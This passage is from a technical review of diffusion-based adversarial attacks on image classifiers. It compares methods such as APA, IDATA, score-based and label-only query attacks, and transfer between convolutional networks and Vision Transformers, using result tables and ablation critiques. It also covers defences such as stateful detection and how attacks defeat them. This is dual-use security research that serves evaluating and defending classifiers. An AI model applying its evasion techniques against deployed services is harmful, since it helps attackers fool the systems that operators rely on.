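APA (Adversary Preferences Alignment) therefore pursues the two aims one after the other.

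**Stage one** fine-tunes the generator on the single photo under attack. It uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The loss is the usual one for diffusion models, the squared error of the noise estimate, computed only on noised versions of this photo. Afterwards the generator tends to reproduce the photo even from a perturbed latent. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on each photo, but to define which pictures count as close to the original.

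Other researchers have also included the classifier's loss in the fine-tuning, so that the generator itself shifts towards pictures that fool the surrogate. They argue that a generator trained on natural pictures assigns low probability to adversarial ones, and that changing only the latent does not alter this.

**Stage two** attacks, with no penalty for dissimilarity. It has three parts.

1. The first part is ACA's update: a gradient with momentum changes the latent $z_T$ over ten rounds.
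2. The second part also steers the individual denoising steps, as AdvDiff does. At each of the last ten steps, APA estimates the clean picture, computes the surrogate's gradient and subtracts a multiple of its direction from the noise estimate. Early estimates are blurry, so APA first blends them with the original. The original's share is $\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}$, which is 80% when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.36$ and 20% when $\bar\alpha_t = 0.96$. Momentum carries over from one step to the next.
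3. The third part, which Jiang and colleagues call diffusion augmentation, makes the latent's gradient less specific to the surrogate. APA averages each step's estimate of the clean picture with the final picture, randomly resizes, pads and brightens the result, and shows all these versions to the surrogate. The latent then follows their average gradient.

The second part also addresses a criticism of earlier attacks. In *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues argue that changing only the initial latent is poorly suited to an iterative process, and they propose a hierarchical attack instead.

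APA has two versions. APA-SG uses ACA's skip gradient and 50 steps. APA-GC uses gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the network's internal values and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This computes the exact gradient with less memory but takes more time, so APA-GC uses only 10 steps.

Jiang and colleagues tested both versions with ACA's four surrogates and ten networks. The table gives the average success rate on the nine networks other than the surrogate.

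| Surrogate | ACA (%) | APA-SG (%) | APA-GC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT-S | 56.9 | 65.9 | 77.5 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 54.4 | 72.1 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 59.5 | 75.3 | 88.0 |
| ViT-B | 58.7 | 66.2 | 74.8 |

Averaged over the surrogates, APA-SG beat ACA by 12.5 points and APA-GC beat it by about 24. Their images also stayed closer to the originals. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LPIPS was 0.37 for ACA, 0.25 for APA-SG and 0.23 for APA-GC. These values are still well above DiffAttack's, although DiffAttack was not part of the comparison.

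APA also lets each latent value change by up to 0.4, compared with 0.1 for ACA. Both methods take ten steps of 0.04, which add up to 0.4, so APA's limit never takes effect. Some of APA's lead may come from these larger changes, which the fine-tuned generator makes practical.

### What the APA ablations show

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Jiang and colleagues switched the parts of stage two on and off.

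| What the attack changes | Steers each step | Augmentation | Gradient | Success on ResNet-50 (%) | Success on nine other networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | No | No | Skip | 96.8 | 48.3 |
| Latent | Yes | No | Skip | 99.7 | 54.9 |
| Latent | No | Yes | Skip | 92.1 | 62.4 |
| Latent | Yes | Yes | Skip | 99.6 | 75.3 |
| Latent | Yes | Yes | Exact | 99.7 | 88.0 |
| Prompt | Yes | Yes | Exact | 99.5 | 62.1 |

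Augmentation alone added 14.1 points and steering each step added 6.6. Together they added 27.0, more than the sum of the two, possibly because steering strengthens the attack but overfits it to the surrogate, and augmentation reduces that overfitting. Augmentation alone lowered success on the surrogate itself, as one would expect if it prevents overfitting.

The first row is essentially ACA's attack run on the fine-tuned generator, and its 48.3% is well below ACA's own 59.5%. Stage one therefore seems to weaken the attack considerably, even with the larger limit on the latent, plausibly because a generator trained to return to the photo will undo part of any change. Stage one keeps the picture recognisable, but APA's strength comes from what stage two adds.

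The 12.7-point difference between the skip and exact gradients is harder to interpret because the number of steps also changes. Jiang and colleagues found that APA-GC weakened beyond 10 steps, which they attribute to errors that build up in long gradient chains. An exact gradient over 50 steps might therefore do worse than 88.0%. Isolating the effect of the gradient would require running the skip gradient with 10 steps as well.

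The team also built a one-stage version of APA that drops the fine-tuning and penalises distance from the original during the attack. Raising the penalty made the images more similar to the originals but weakened the attack, and two-stage APA achieved a better balance of similarity and attack strength. This supports the two-stage design as a whole, but it does not show that separating the two aims helps, because the one-stage version also lacks the fine-tuned generator, which could account for the difference by itself. Testing a version with both the fine-tuning and the penalty would show which explanation is right.

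DiffAttack failed when it changed the text vectors instead of the latent, as the other networks still classified 80.1% of the pictures correctly. APA's prompt version, in the last row of the table, fooled other networks on 62.1% of pictures, slightly more than ACA, with an LPIPS of only 0.09. It used a better surrogate than the DiffAttack experiment and accepts any wrong label, whereas DiffAttack's text variant aimed at a particular one. Changing the text evidently can work, and it looks like the best of APA's versions for someone who cares most about keeping the picture unchanged.

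### IDATA: denoising steps that run backwards

*IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the memory problem by changing the sampler. A backward pass needs the input of every denoising step, but the program would not have to store these inputs if it could compute each one from the step's output.

The input of an ordinary DDIM step cannot be computed directly from its output. Suppose, as a toy example, that the step adds 0.1 times the noise estimate to the latent and that the estimate for a value $v$ is $v^2$. An input of 2 becomes 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4. Getting back from 2.4 to 2 means subtracting 0.1 times the estimate for 2, which requires already knowing that the input was 2.

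IDATA adapts a solution from EDICT, an earlier method for exact inversion. It runs two copies of the latent, $z^x$ and $z^y$, and updates each one with a noise estimate computed from the other:

$$u^x = a\,z^x + b\,\epsilon_\theta(z^y), \qquad u^y = a\,z^y + b\,\epsilon_\theta(u^x).$$

In the toy example, $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$. Starting from $z^x = 2$ and $z^y = 3$, the step gives $u^x = 2 + 0.1 \times 9 = 2.9$ and then $u^y = 3 + 0.1 \times 2.9^2 = 3.841$. To undo the step, the program uses the 2.9 it already has to compute the estimate and recover $z^y = 3.841 - 0.841 = 3$. It then computes the estimate for 3 and recovers $z^x = 2.9 - 0.9 = 2$. After each step, IDATA also mixes a little of each copy into the other to keep them from drifting apart. This mixing is just as easy to undo.

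During the backward pass, the attack reconstructs the input and computes the gradient one step at a time, so memory use no longer depends on the length of the chain. But each step needs two noise estimates instead of one, and the reconstruction must compute both again.

The other new part of IDATA is that it changes only a coarse version of the latent. A Haar wavelet transform produces this version at half the resolution and separates out the remaining fine detail. Adding $\delta$ to one coarse value raises all four latent values in a 2 × 2 block by $\delta/2$. For a 224 × 224 picture, such a block covers about 16 × 16 pixels, so the attack cannot encode a finer pattern directly. Pan and colleagues chose this constraint after decoding the two parts of noised latents separately. The coarse part preserved layout and object shapes, while the detail quickly lost its meaning as the noise increased.

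IDATA inverts 20 of 50 steps, uses the label's name as the prompt and updates the coarse change 20 times with momentum. Its loss combines the surrogate's cross-entropy with twice the LPIPS distance from the original. Jiang and colleagues argue against this kind of weighted sum, yet IDATA's images have an LPIPS of only about 0.13. A shallower inversion and a direct penalty on perceptual distance may be enough to prevent the worst reward hacking without fine-tuning.

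Pan and colleagues tested IDATA on the eleven networks from the DiffAttack experiments. Its average success rate on networks other than the surrogate was 62.7% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, 65.0% with Swin-B, 56.6% with Mixer-B and 37.6% with Inception-v3. The published average for Inception-v3 is higher, at 43.0%, because it includes the surrogate itself.

IDATA came first with all four surrogates, but never by more than 1.8 points. The runners-up were ACA and the method in *DiffAdvMAP* (Pan, Chen and Zhang, 2025), which tied with DiffAttack on ResNet-50 and is built around a similar trade-off between image quality and transfer. For a single network, a success rate near 60% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Averaging over ten networks reduces this error only partly, because the same images tend to fool several of them.

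The team repeated the test on photos of birds and cars, using each of three convolutional networks as the surrogate. IDATA again had the highest average in all six cases, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. This lead is small, but it is consistent enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it. None of these comparisons included APA.

### What IDATA's two parts contribute

Pan and colleagues also ran the attack without each of its two new parts. The success rates match those with Swin-B as the surrogate.

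| Invertible steps | Coarse changes only | Average success on other networks (%) | LPIPS | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 67.1 | 0.162 | 37.9 |
| No | Yes | 64.4 | 0.143 | 37.9 |
| Yes | No | 67.3 | 0.159 | 13.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 65.0 | 0.138 | 13.1 |

The invertible steps cut memory use by about two thirds and left the attack's strength almost unchanged. With them, the attack fits on a 16 GB consumer card. However, the table compares them only with storing every step, and gradient checkpointing would also have saved memory.

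Pan and colleagues' ablation supports their claim that the coarse constraint improves appearance, but not their claim that it improves transfer. Adding the constraint lowered LPIPS by about 0.02 and the success rate by 2.3 to 2.7 points. Without either new part, the attack transferred better than the full IDATA and every rival in the main comparison with Swin-B. Its transfer must therefore come from something else in the set-up, perhaps the deeper inversion or the momentum.

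The wavelet constraint might still be worthwhile if it reduces the attack's success less than other ways of reaching the same LPIPS, such as a heavier penalty in the loss. But it may partly duplicate what the decoder already does. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the image's compressed representation in Stable Diffusion without any denoising, and the resulting changes are mostly low-frequency even without a wavelet constraint. Skipping denoising also avoids the long gradient chain.

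Attacking from a noisier latent improved transfer, but at 24 steps the images exceeded the LPIPS limit of 0.14 that Pan and colleagues had set, so they stopped at 20. The memory savings let the attack run on a smaller GPU, but damage to the image still limits how many steps it can use.

### Which changes have evidence of their own

APA's augmentation and its steering of each step are the best-supported improvements to transfer, because the ablation changed one at a time and the gains were large. ACA's momentum was also tested directly, but with only one surrogate model. The evidence for IDATA's invertible steps is equally direct, but it concerns memory savings rather than transfer.

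The evidence for using an exact gradient is weaker because APA-GC also changed the number of steps, and no published comparison isolates the effect of the skip gradient in ACA. The evidence for separating the two preferences in APA comes from a comparison that also removed the fine-tuning. Neither of IDATA's new parts explains its lead over other attacks.

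## Querying the victim during denoising

Attacks such as AdvDiff need the gradient of the victim or a surrogate model at each denoising step. In November 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues published a score-based attack that needs neither. The attacker sends intermediate images to the victim and estimates its gradient from the probabilities it returns. The team believes no earlier attack had combined score-based queries with the denoising process.

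### Estimating a gradient from probabilities

Let $S(x)$ be the logarithm of the probability that the victim gives to the most likely wrong label for the picture decoded from the latent $x$. The attacker wants to raise $S$. To find out how, they draw $q$ random directions $u_k$, shift the latent a small distance $\eta$ along each one and measure how much the score changes:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{S(x + \eta u_k) - S(x)}{\eta}\, u_k.$$

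Suppose the latent has only two values and the current score is −3.0. With $\eta = 0.05$, a shift along (1, −0.5) raises the score to −2.9. The slope is 0.1/0.05 = 2, so this direction contributes (2, −1). A shift along (−0.4, 0.8) lowers the score to −3.06. The slope is −0.06/0.05 = −1.2, so this direction contributes (0.48, −0.96). The average is (1.24, −0.98), so the attacker raises the first value and lowers the second.

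This estimator comes from ZOsignSGD, the most effective of six existing query attacks that Chen and colleagues moved from pixels to the latent. It keeps only the signs of the estimate and moves every latent value by 0.05. NES, another of the six, compares $S(x + \eta u_k)$ with $S(x - \eta u_k)$. This is more accurate per direction but takes two new queries for each direction.

The team used 30 directions per estimate, which is very few for a latent of 3,136 numbers. If the score changed linearly over such small shifts, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient would be about $\sqrt{q/n}$ for $q$ directions and $n$ adjustable numbers. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions. The formula gives 0.10 for the latent and 0.014 for the image's 150,528 pixel values. Searching in the latent should therefore give a better, though still rough,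 direction for the same number of queries.

### Alternating search and denoising

1. The attack inverts the photo as DiffAttack does, over the last 5 of 20 steps.
2. The attacker spends up to $Q$ queries on changing the inverted latent. No value may move more than 0.1 from where it was when this search began.
3. The diffusion model takes one denoising step. The attacker then spends up to $Q$ more queries on the result, with a fresh limit of 0.1. This repeats for all five steps.
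4. The decoder turns the final latent into the adversarial example.

The attack runs six searches, so it makes at most 6 × 60 = 360 queries per image with $Q = 60$ and 6 × 120 = 720 with $Q = 120$. It may make fewer, because a search stops as soon as the victim mislabels a candidate. Denoising then continues and may restore the correct label, in which case the next search has to fool the victim again.

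ZOsignSGD can make only one move of 0.05 with 30 queries, but 60 queries allow two, just enough to reach the limit. This may partly explain why the average accuracy of ResNet-50 and ViT-B was 53.9% with 30 queries per search but 22.4% with 60. It fell to 7.4% with 240.

To test the alternation, Chen and colleagues also used all 360 queries on the first latent, scoring each candidate on its fully denoised picture. ResNet-50's accuracy was 34.5% under this attack and 21.8% under the alternating version. But the alternating version gets a fresh limit six times, so it can change the picture more. When the team raised the first-latent version's single limit from 0.1 to 0.15, accuracy fell to 20.9% with an FID of 58.9, about the same as the 21.6% and 59.8 from an alternating run.

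The main benefit of alternating is therefore speed. It cut the time per image from 46.5 seconds to 10.3, because the victim classifies decoded intermediate latents and the attacker doesn't have to finish denoising for every query. DiffAttack took 18.3 seconds per image on the same GPU.

### Two ways to use the prompt

In the basic attack, the prompt names the correct label, so each denoising step pulls the image back towards that label. Chen and colleagues propose two ways to make the prompt help the attack instead.

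Adaptive-target guidance adds a pull towards the victim's current runner-up, the most likely label other than the correct one:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t) + w\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_{\text{true}}) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)] + s\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c_{\text{runner-up}}) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t)].$$

The tests used $w = 2.5$ and set $s$ to 1.5 or 2.5. At the higher setting, the wrong label has the same weight as the correct one, which helps explain why its features can appear in the picture. One query per step identifies the runner-up label, and the diffusion model supplies the direction, so the guidance adds only five queries per image.

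Target-search guidance keeps the correct label but looks for a small change to its text embedding $c$ that raises the victim's score. The attacker tries 60 random changes, estimates a gradient with the same formula as before and takes one step:

$$c_{\text{adv}} = c_{\text{true}} + \eta_c\, \text{sign}(\hat{g}_c).$$

This takes 61 queries, including one for the unchanged prompt, at each of five steps, for a total of 305 per image. It also roughly doubles the time, because the diffusion model must make a new noise estimate for every trial prompt.

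An ablation with ZOsignSGD, $Q = 60$ and $s = 1.5$ separates the parts. Without an attack, ResNet-50's accuracy is 92.7%.

| What the attack uses | Maximum queries | Accuracy of ResNet-50 (%) | Accuracy of ViT-B (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up guidance only | 5 | 85.2 | 88.8 | 59.5 |
| Prompt search only | 305 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 58.3 |
| Latent search only | 360 | 20.8 | 24.0 | 59.9 |
| Latent search and runner-up guidance | 365 | 14.2 | 17.3 | 63.2 |
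| Latent search and prompt search | 665 | 13.9 | 18.7 | 60.5 |

Most of the attack's strength comes from changing the latent. The prompt search is much weaker than the latent search on a similar budget. Runner-up guidance has little effect on its own, but this comparison is less fair because it uses almost no information from the victim.

Using both kinds of guidance with the latent search lowered accuracy to 9.6% on ResNet-50 and 14.1% on ViT-B, with up to 670 queries and an FID of about 64. The plain latent search with 720 queries reached 10.3% and 13.1%, with an FID near 60. An attacker who can make that many queries gains little from adding guidance to the search.

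### Results on eleven undefended victims

Chen and colleagues separately attacked each of the eleven networks from the DiffAttack tests. The table gives the averages for ZOsignSGD. The two figures for the untouched photos are 89.4% and 57.8.

| Guidance | Maximum queries | Average accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 21.3 | 59.4 |
| Runner-up, $s = 1.5$ | 365 | 14.6 | 62.8 |
| Runner-up, $s = 2.5$ | 365 | 11.7 | 67.5 |
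| Prompt search | 665 | 15.4 | 60.1 |
| None | 720 | 12.1 | 59.6 |
| Runner-up, $s = 1.5$ | 725 | 7.9 | 63.0 |
| Runner-up, $s = 2.5$ | 725 | 6.1 | 67.4 |

Extra queries lower accuracy with almost no effect on FID, whereas runner-up guidance saves queries but lowers image quality. For ZOsignSGD, the prompt search is a poor use of queries, since using a similar number on the latent reduces accuracy to 12.1% instead of 15.4%. The prompt search helped some weaker search methods more. SimBA, which changes one latent value at a time, left accuracy at 70.8% with 720 queries and at 55.0% when about half of them went to the prompt. SimBA's poor results are unsurprising, because a search of 60 queries can test at most 60 of the 3,136 latent values.

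The strongest transfer attack in the comparison, APA-GC, reduced average accuracy to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0. That average includes poor surrogates, which a real attacker would avoid. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, APA-GC reduced accuracy to about 12% in its own team's tests, though these used partly different networks. The query attack may therefore be only slightly stronger than APA-GC with a well-chosen surrogate. Its advantage in image quality is clearer, with an average LPIPS of 0.107 at 720 queries, compared with 0.220 for APA-GC.

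Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with a score-based attack on pixels, which would show how the diffusion model affects the number of queries needed. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison. It reports that Square Attack, which changes random square patches, succeeded on 99.5% of pictures against an undefended ResNet-50, with each pixel changed by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The successful attacks took 134 queries on average. The latent search used up to 720 queries and still left ResNet-50 with 10.3% accuracy. The pictures and network weights may differ, but the diffusion model does not seem to save queries, so its benefit would have to be more natural pictures.

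### When the victim returns only a label

An attacker who sees only the predicted label cannot measure small improvements. Wang's AdvDiffEdit therefore draws random edits until one changes the label, then tries to make that edit less visible.

1. The attacker adds noise to the photo's latent, starting at 30% of the full noise schedule, and tries up to 50 random noise draws. For each, the diffusion model makes a one-step estimate of the clean picture, and the attacker sends this estimate to the victim.
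2. When an estimate changes the label, the attacker makes small random adjustments to the noise. They keep an adjustment if the label stays wrong and the estimate moves closer to the original photo.
3. The model then denoises fully. If the victim mislabels the result, the attack ends. If the correct label has returned, the attacker repeats the process with less noise. If no draw worked in the first place, they try more noise.

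AdvDiffEdit fooled ResNet-50 on 96.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photos with roughly 1,000 queries per photo. HSJA (HopSkipJumpAttack), a label-only pixel attack, reached 92.0% with 5,000. The diffusion edits resembled natural photos much more closely (FID 68.2 against 115.0) but differed more from their originals (LPIPS 0.144 against 0.043).

The attack's success depends heavily on the amount of noise. With noise capped at 30% of the schedule, it succeeded on only 5.6% of photos, and caps of 40%, 50% and 60% raised this to 35.5%, 75.4% and 97.3%. These figures exclude the second step's refinement, which lowered success by up to 4.8 points. Most photos therefore needed far more noise than DiffAttack uses, and about a fifth needed more than half the schedule. Wang stops at 60% to avoid large changes in meaning. Even below that cap, a random edit may change the label by changing the object itself, and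 the attacker cannot tell from the victim's answer whether this has happened.

Chen and colleagues tested a different label-only attack, Latent-HSJA, against ResNet-50. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, describe the original version as HSJA run in a GAN's latent space, with a budget of under 20,000 queries. The attack starts from a picture of another class and moves along the victim's decision boundary towards the original photo. Chen and colleagues instead ran it on the inverted diffusion latent and generated each candidate with the remaining denoising steps.

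| Attack | Queries | Accuracy (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-HSJA | 360 | 37.9 | 67.5 |
| Latent-HSJA | 720 | 39.4 | 66.0 |
| Latent-HSJA | 3,600 | 41.3 | 61.6 |
| Latent-HSJA | 7,200 | 45.2 | 60.9 |
| ZOsignSGD in the latent | 360 | 20.8 | 59.6 |
| ZOsignSGD in the latent | 720 | 10.3 | 59.6 |

Latent-HSJA seems to get weaker as it uses more queries. Chen and colleagues found that many of its images return to the correct label once saved in 8-bit format, which rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels. HSJA ends almost exactly on the boundary between two labels, so this small change can push the image back across. More queries bring the image closer to the original photo and make it look better, but they don't keep it away from the boundary.

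This is a problem for the attack as tested, but it looks easy to fix. An attacker could round every candidate before sending it, which a service that accepts ordinary image files would require anyway. HSJA keeps only candidates that the victim mislabels, so the victim would then also mislabel the saved picture. The accuracy column therefore probably understates what a label-only attacker can do, and picture quality at a given number of queries would be a better comparison.

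Khine and colleagues also address poor reconstruction. Their attack decodes the altered and unaltered latents and adds only the difference between the results to the original photo, so most reconstruction errors cancel. It reached an LPIPS below 0.01 with 5,000 label-only queries, using an ordinary autoencoder without diffusion.

### What query access assumes

The score-based attack needs a service that returns probabilities. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, reports that most real services return scores for the few most likely labels, but Khine and colleagues write that commercial services typically return only the label. Scores for those few labels would be enough for Chen and colleagues' attack, because the score it uses always belongs to one of the victim's top two labels. The scores also need enough decimal places. If the runner-up's probability rises from 0.011 to 0.014 and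 the service rounds both to 0.01, the attacker sees no change.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) shows how to build a substitute score from labels alone. The attacker adds random noise to many copies of an image and averages how highly the victim ranks the wrong label. Each copy requires its own query, so if each score took 20 copies, a budget of 360 queries would grow to 7,200.

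A service can also return misleading probabilities while leaving the label unchanged. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) alter the gap between the top two scores so that a change that appears to help the attack may actually weaken it. Under Square Attack, a WideResNet-50 kept 1.6% accuracy without the defence and 72.3% with it. When Fu and colleagues adapted the attack to accept some apparently worse candidates, the defended network still kept 60.9%. Javeri and colleagues' defence reduced Square Attack's success on ViT-B from 97.9% to 33.8%. These were pixel attacks, but the defences should also hinder latent attacks, which use the same scores. Fu and colleagues point out that label-only attacks are unaffected.

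Query limits are a simpler obstacle. Attacking 1,000 images at the full budget takes 360,000 to 720,000 queries, whereas CDMA, after its long training, often needs only one query per image.

The queries for one photo also resemble each other, which a service can detect. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of queries to detect attacks in progress. Later systems reject a picture that is too similar to an earlier one, even if it comes from another account. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Hooda and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that defeated four such systems by using their rejections to learn how different the next query had to be. Success rates rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

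Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, responded with a detector that also checks for a trend in the probabilities of similar queries. On ImageNet it identified attacks within 45 queries on average, and it withstood Feng and colleagues' method. A latent search with $Q = 60$ could make that many queries before the first denoising step. However, Lee and colleagues tested pixel attacks, and their detector compares small windows of pixels. Changes to a latent alter texture across the whole image, so the detector might find fewer matching windows and need more queries to detect the attack.

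## Transfer between convolutional networks and Vision Transformers

Convolutional networks and Vision Transformers can label photos equally well, but they process them differently. A convolutional network slides small filters, often three pixels wide, across the picture. Its early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these responses over larger areas. The Vision Transformer ViT-B cuts a 224 × 224 picture into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, turns each patch into a vector and relates every patch to all the others from the first layer on.

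A change that fools one kind of network may have little effect on the other. Li and colleagues argue that attacks on convolutional networks often exploit a bias towards texture that transformers do not share. As a toy example, suppose an attack changes four neighbouring pixels by +16, −16, +16 and −16. The output of a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one before it changes by 32, −32 and 32, a strong response to a faint pattern. An equally weighted sum of the four pixels does not change. A real transformer learns unequal weights for the pixels in a patch, so some fine pattern would affect it strongly, though probably not the one in this example.

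### DiffAttack's results by type of network

The DiffAttack tests used nine surrogates and eleven victims. The table groups the individual results of Chen and colleagues by type of victim and compares DiffAttack with the pixel attack S²I-FGSM. Figures are average accuracies in per cent, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The averages exclude the surrogate itself, and the last two columns also include the MLP-Mixers, which are neither convolutional networks nor Transformers.

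| Surrogate | Convolutional, S²I-FGSM | Convolutional, DiffAttack | Transformers, S²I-FGSM | Transformers, DiffAttack | All ten, S²I-FGSM | All ten, DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19.6 | 29.8 | 60.2 | 46.8 | 40.9 | 39.2 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 69.0 | 47.7 | 49.0 | 38.2 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 31.5 | 32.2 | 70.0 | 49.2 | 50.5 | 40.5 |
| Inception-v3 | 57.4 | 61.9 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 67.8 | 65.4 |
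| ConvNeXt | 13.8 | 23.3 | 25.4 | 20.9 | 20.5 | 22.2 |
| Swin-B | 38.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 37.0 | 41.1 | 38.8 |
| ViT-B | 44.9 | 38.5 | 20.5 | 24.2 | 32.4 | 32.2 |
| DeiT-B | 37.3 | 38.3 | 12.9 | 22.2 | 25.7 | 31.2 |
| Mixer-B | 57.1 | 51.4 | 47.9 | 47.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack and S²I-FGSM had similar average strength, but DiffAttack was stronger against transformers and weaker against other convolutional networks. ViT-B's accuracy was 48.8% under DiffAttack and 63.9% under S²I-FGSM, while MobileNet-v2's was 22.9% and 6.6%, respectively. The same pattern held for all five convolutional surrogates.

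Transformer surrogates gave less regular results. ViT-B reversed the pattern, with DiffAttack stronger against convolutional networks and weaker against other transformers. With Swin-B, DiffAttack was stronger against transformers, and with DeiT-B it was weaker against both types. DeiT-B has almost the same design as ViT-B, and S²I-FGSM exploited this similarity, reducing ViT-B's accuracy to 6.7%, compared with 22.4% for DiffAttack. These results broadly fit the DiffAttack paper's explanation that fine noise exploits weaknesses specific to the surrogate and closely related networks, while broader changes affect a wider range of networks.

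S²I-FGSM was not always the best pixel attack. Compared with the best pixel attack for each surrogate, DiffAttack's average was 10.8 points lower with VGG-19, 9.4 lower with MobileNet-v2 and only 0.2 lower with ViT-B. It was 1.7 points higher with ConvNeXt, 5.5 higher with DeiT-B and 7.0 higher with Inception-v3, where the best pixel attack was PI-FGSM, at 58.4%.

The choice of surrogate mattered much more than the choice between these attacks. DiffAttack's average ranged from 22.2% with ConvNeXt, the strongest of the nine surrogates, to 65.4% with Inception-v3, the weakest. With ConvNeXt, S²I-FGSM was slightly stronger than DiffAttack but distorted the images more.

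ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, but its designers modelled much of its layout on Swin, a transformer. With ConvNeXt as the surrogate, S²I-FGSM reduced Swin-B's accuracy to 4.2% but reduced that of ResNet-50, which is also convolutional, only to 13.6%. When Swin-B was the surrogate, both attacks transferred best to ConvNeXt. Similarity of design therefore seems to predict transfer better than whether a network uses convolutions.

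These tests also ran S²I-FGSM without momentum, which most modern transfer attacks include. Chen and colleagues added momentum in a separate test with VGG-19 as the surrogate.

| Attack from VGG-19 | Four convolutional networks (%) | Four transformers (%) | All ten networks (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S²I-FGSM | 27.6 | 69.0 | 49.0 | 82.9 |
| S²I-FGSM with momentum | 13.6 | 48.1 | 31.4 | 100.0 |
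| S²I-FGSM with momentum and random resizing | 9.9 | 41.4 | 26.2 | 104.5 |
| DiffAttack | 28.3 | 47.7 | 38.2 | 63.9 |
| DiffAttack without structure controls | 21.8 | 31.2 | 25.5 | 96.2 |

Momentum alone erased DiffAttack's lead on transformers. The team considers it unfair to compare a single attack with a combination of several, and the combinations do raise the FID considerably. The comparison in the last row is fairer because DiffAttack may distort images by a similar amount. The overall averages there are nearly equal, but DiffAttack is again about 10 points stronger against transformers and 12 points weaker against convolutional networks.

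### Adding a second surrogate

One way to try to fool both types of network is to use one of each as surrogates. DiffAttack tested four such pairs without the attention loss. The table gives the average accuracy of the nine remaining networks.

| Surrogates | S²I-FGSM (%) | DiffAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 and ResNet-50 | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| VGG-19 and Swin-B | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| VGG-19 and Mixer-L | 37.5 | 34.1 |
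| ResNet-50 and ViT-B | 23.9 | 24.0 |

Pairing VGG-19 with a transformer lowered accuracy only slightly more than pairing it with a second convolutional network, even when the victims were transformers. Attacks using VGG-19 alone left ViT-B, DeiT-B and DeiT-S with an average accuracy of 49.7%. Adding Swin-B reduced this to 31.3%, and adding ResNet-50 reduced it to 33.6%. Perhaps a change that has to fool two networks, whatever their architectures, depends less on the peculiarities of either one.

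Using ResNet-50 and ViT-B together as surrogates almost closed the gap between convolutional networks and transformers. DiffAttack reduced average accuracy to 22.5% on four convolutional networks and 23.9% on three transformers, compared with 29.8% and 46.1% on the same networks when ResNet-50 was the only surrogate. But with both surrogates, DiffAttack no longer had an advantage over S²I-FGSM, possibly because two of the three transformers were DeiT networks, which are closely related to ViT-B.

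Grouping the victim models by architecture also helps explain why replacing the attention loss with CLIP gained so little. The CLIP model in that test was itself a Vision Transformer, and using it lowered the average for transformers from 47.7% to 43.1% but raised the average for convolutional networks from 28.3% to 31.2%.

### A benchmark with stronger pixel attacks

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under common settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. They found that many papers had compared their attacks with weak baselines. They concluded that DiffAttack's focus on subtle changes makes it less successful on other networks, especially convolutional ones.

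The benchmark reports attack success rates, so higher values here mean stronger attacks. The table averages its results for three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Convolutional networks (%) | Transformers (%) | ViT alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 14.5 |
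| DiffAttack | 49.9 | 41.7 | 30.7 |
| S²I-FGSM with momentum | 86.1 | 67.8 | 50.7 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 94.8 | 90.6 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, DiffAttack's average success rate on MobileNet-v2, Inception-v3, ViT and Swin was 44.1%, much lower than the 63.4% implied by the accuracies its own team reported. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues clipped its images to a pixel limit, which would have removed part of the attack. They state a limit of 16/255 for their attacks and do not mention an exception for DiffAttack, which normally has no such limit.

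However, MI-FGSM's average success rate on these four networks fell by just as much, from 54.2% to 33.4%, even though both teams used the same pixel limit, step size and number of rounds. Clipping cannot explain that drop, because MI-FGSM always stays within the limit. The two teams probably used different versions of the networks, and those in the benchmark were harder to transfer to. The fall in DiffAttack's success rate may have the same cause.

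DiffAttack's ranking changed mainly because the benchmark compared it with stronger attacks. It was as successful as MI-FGSM on convolutional networks and clearly better on transformers, much as in the original tests, but it was less successful than S²I-FGSM with momentum on all seven networks. Both sets of results support the claim that DiffAttack loses less strength than ordinary pixel attacks when transferred from convolutional networks to transformers. Neither supports calling it the strongest transfer attack, unless the changes must also be hard to see, which the benchmark did not measure.

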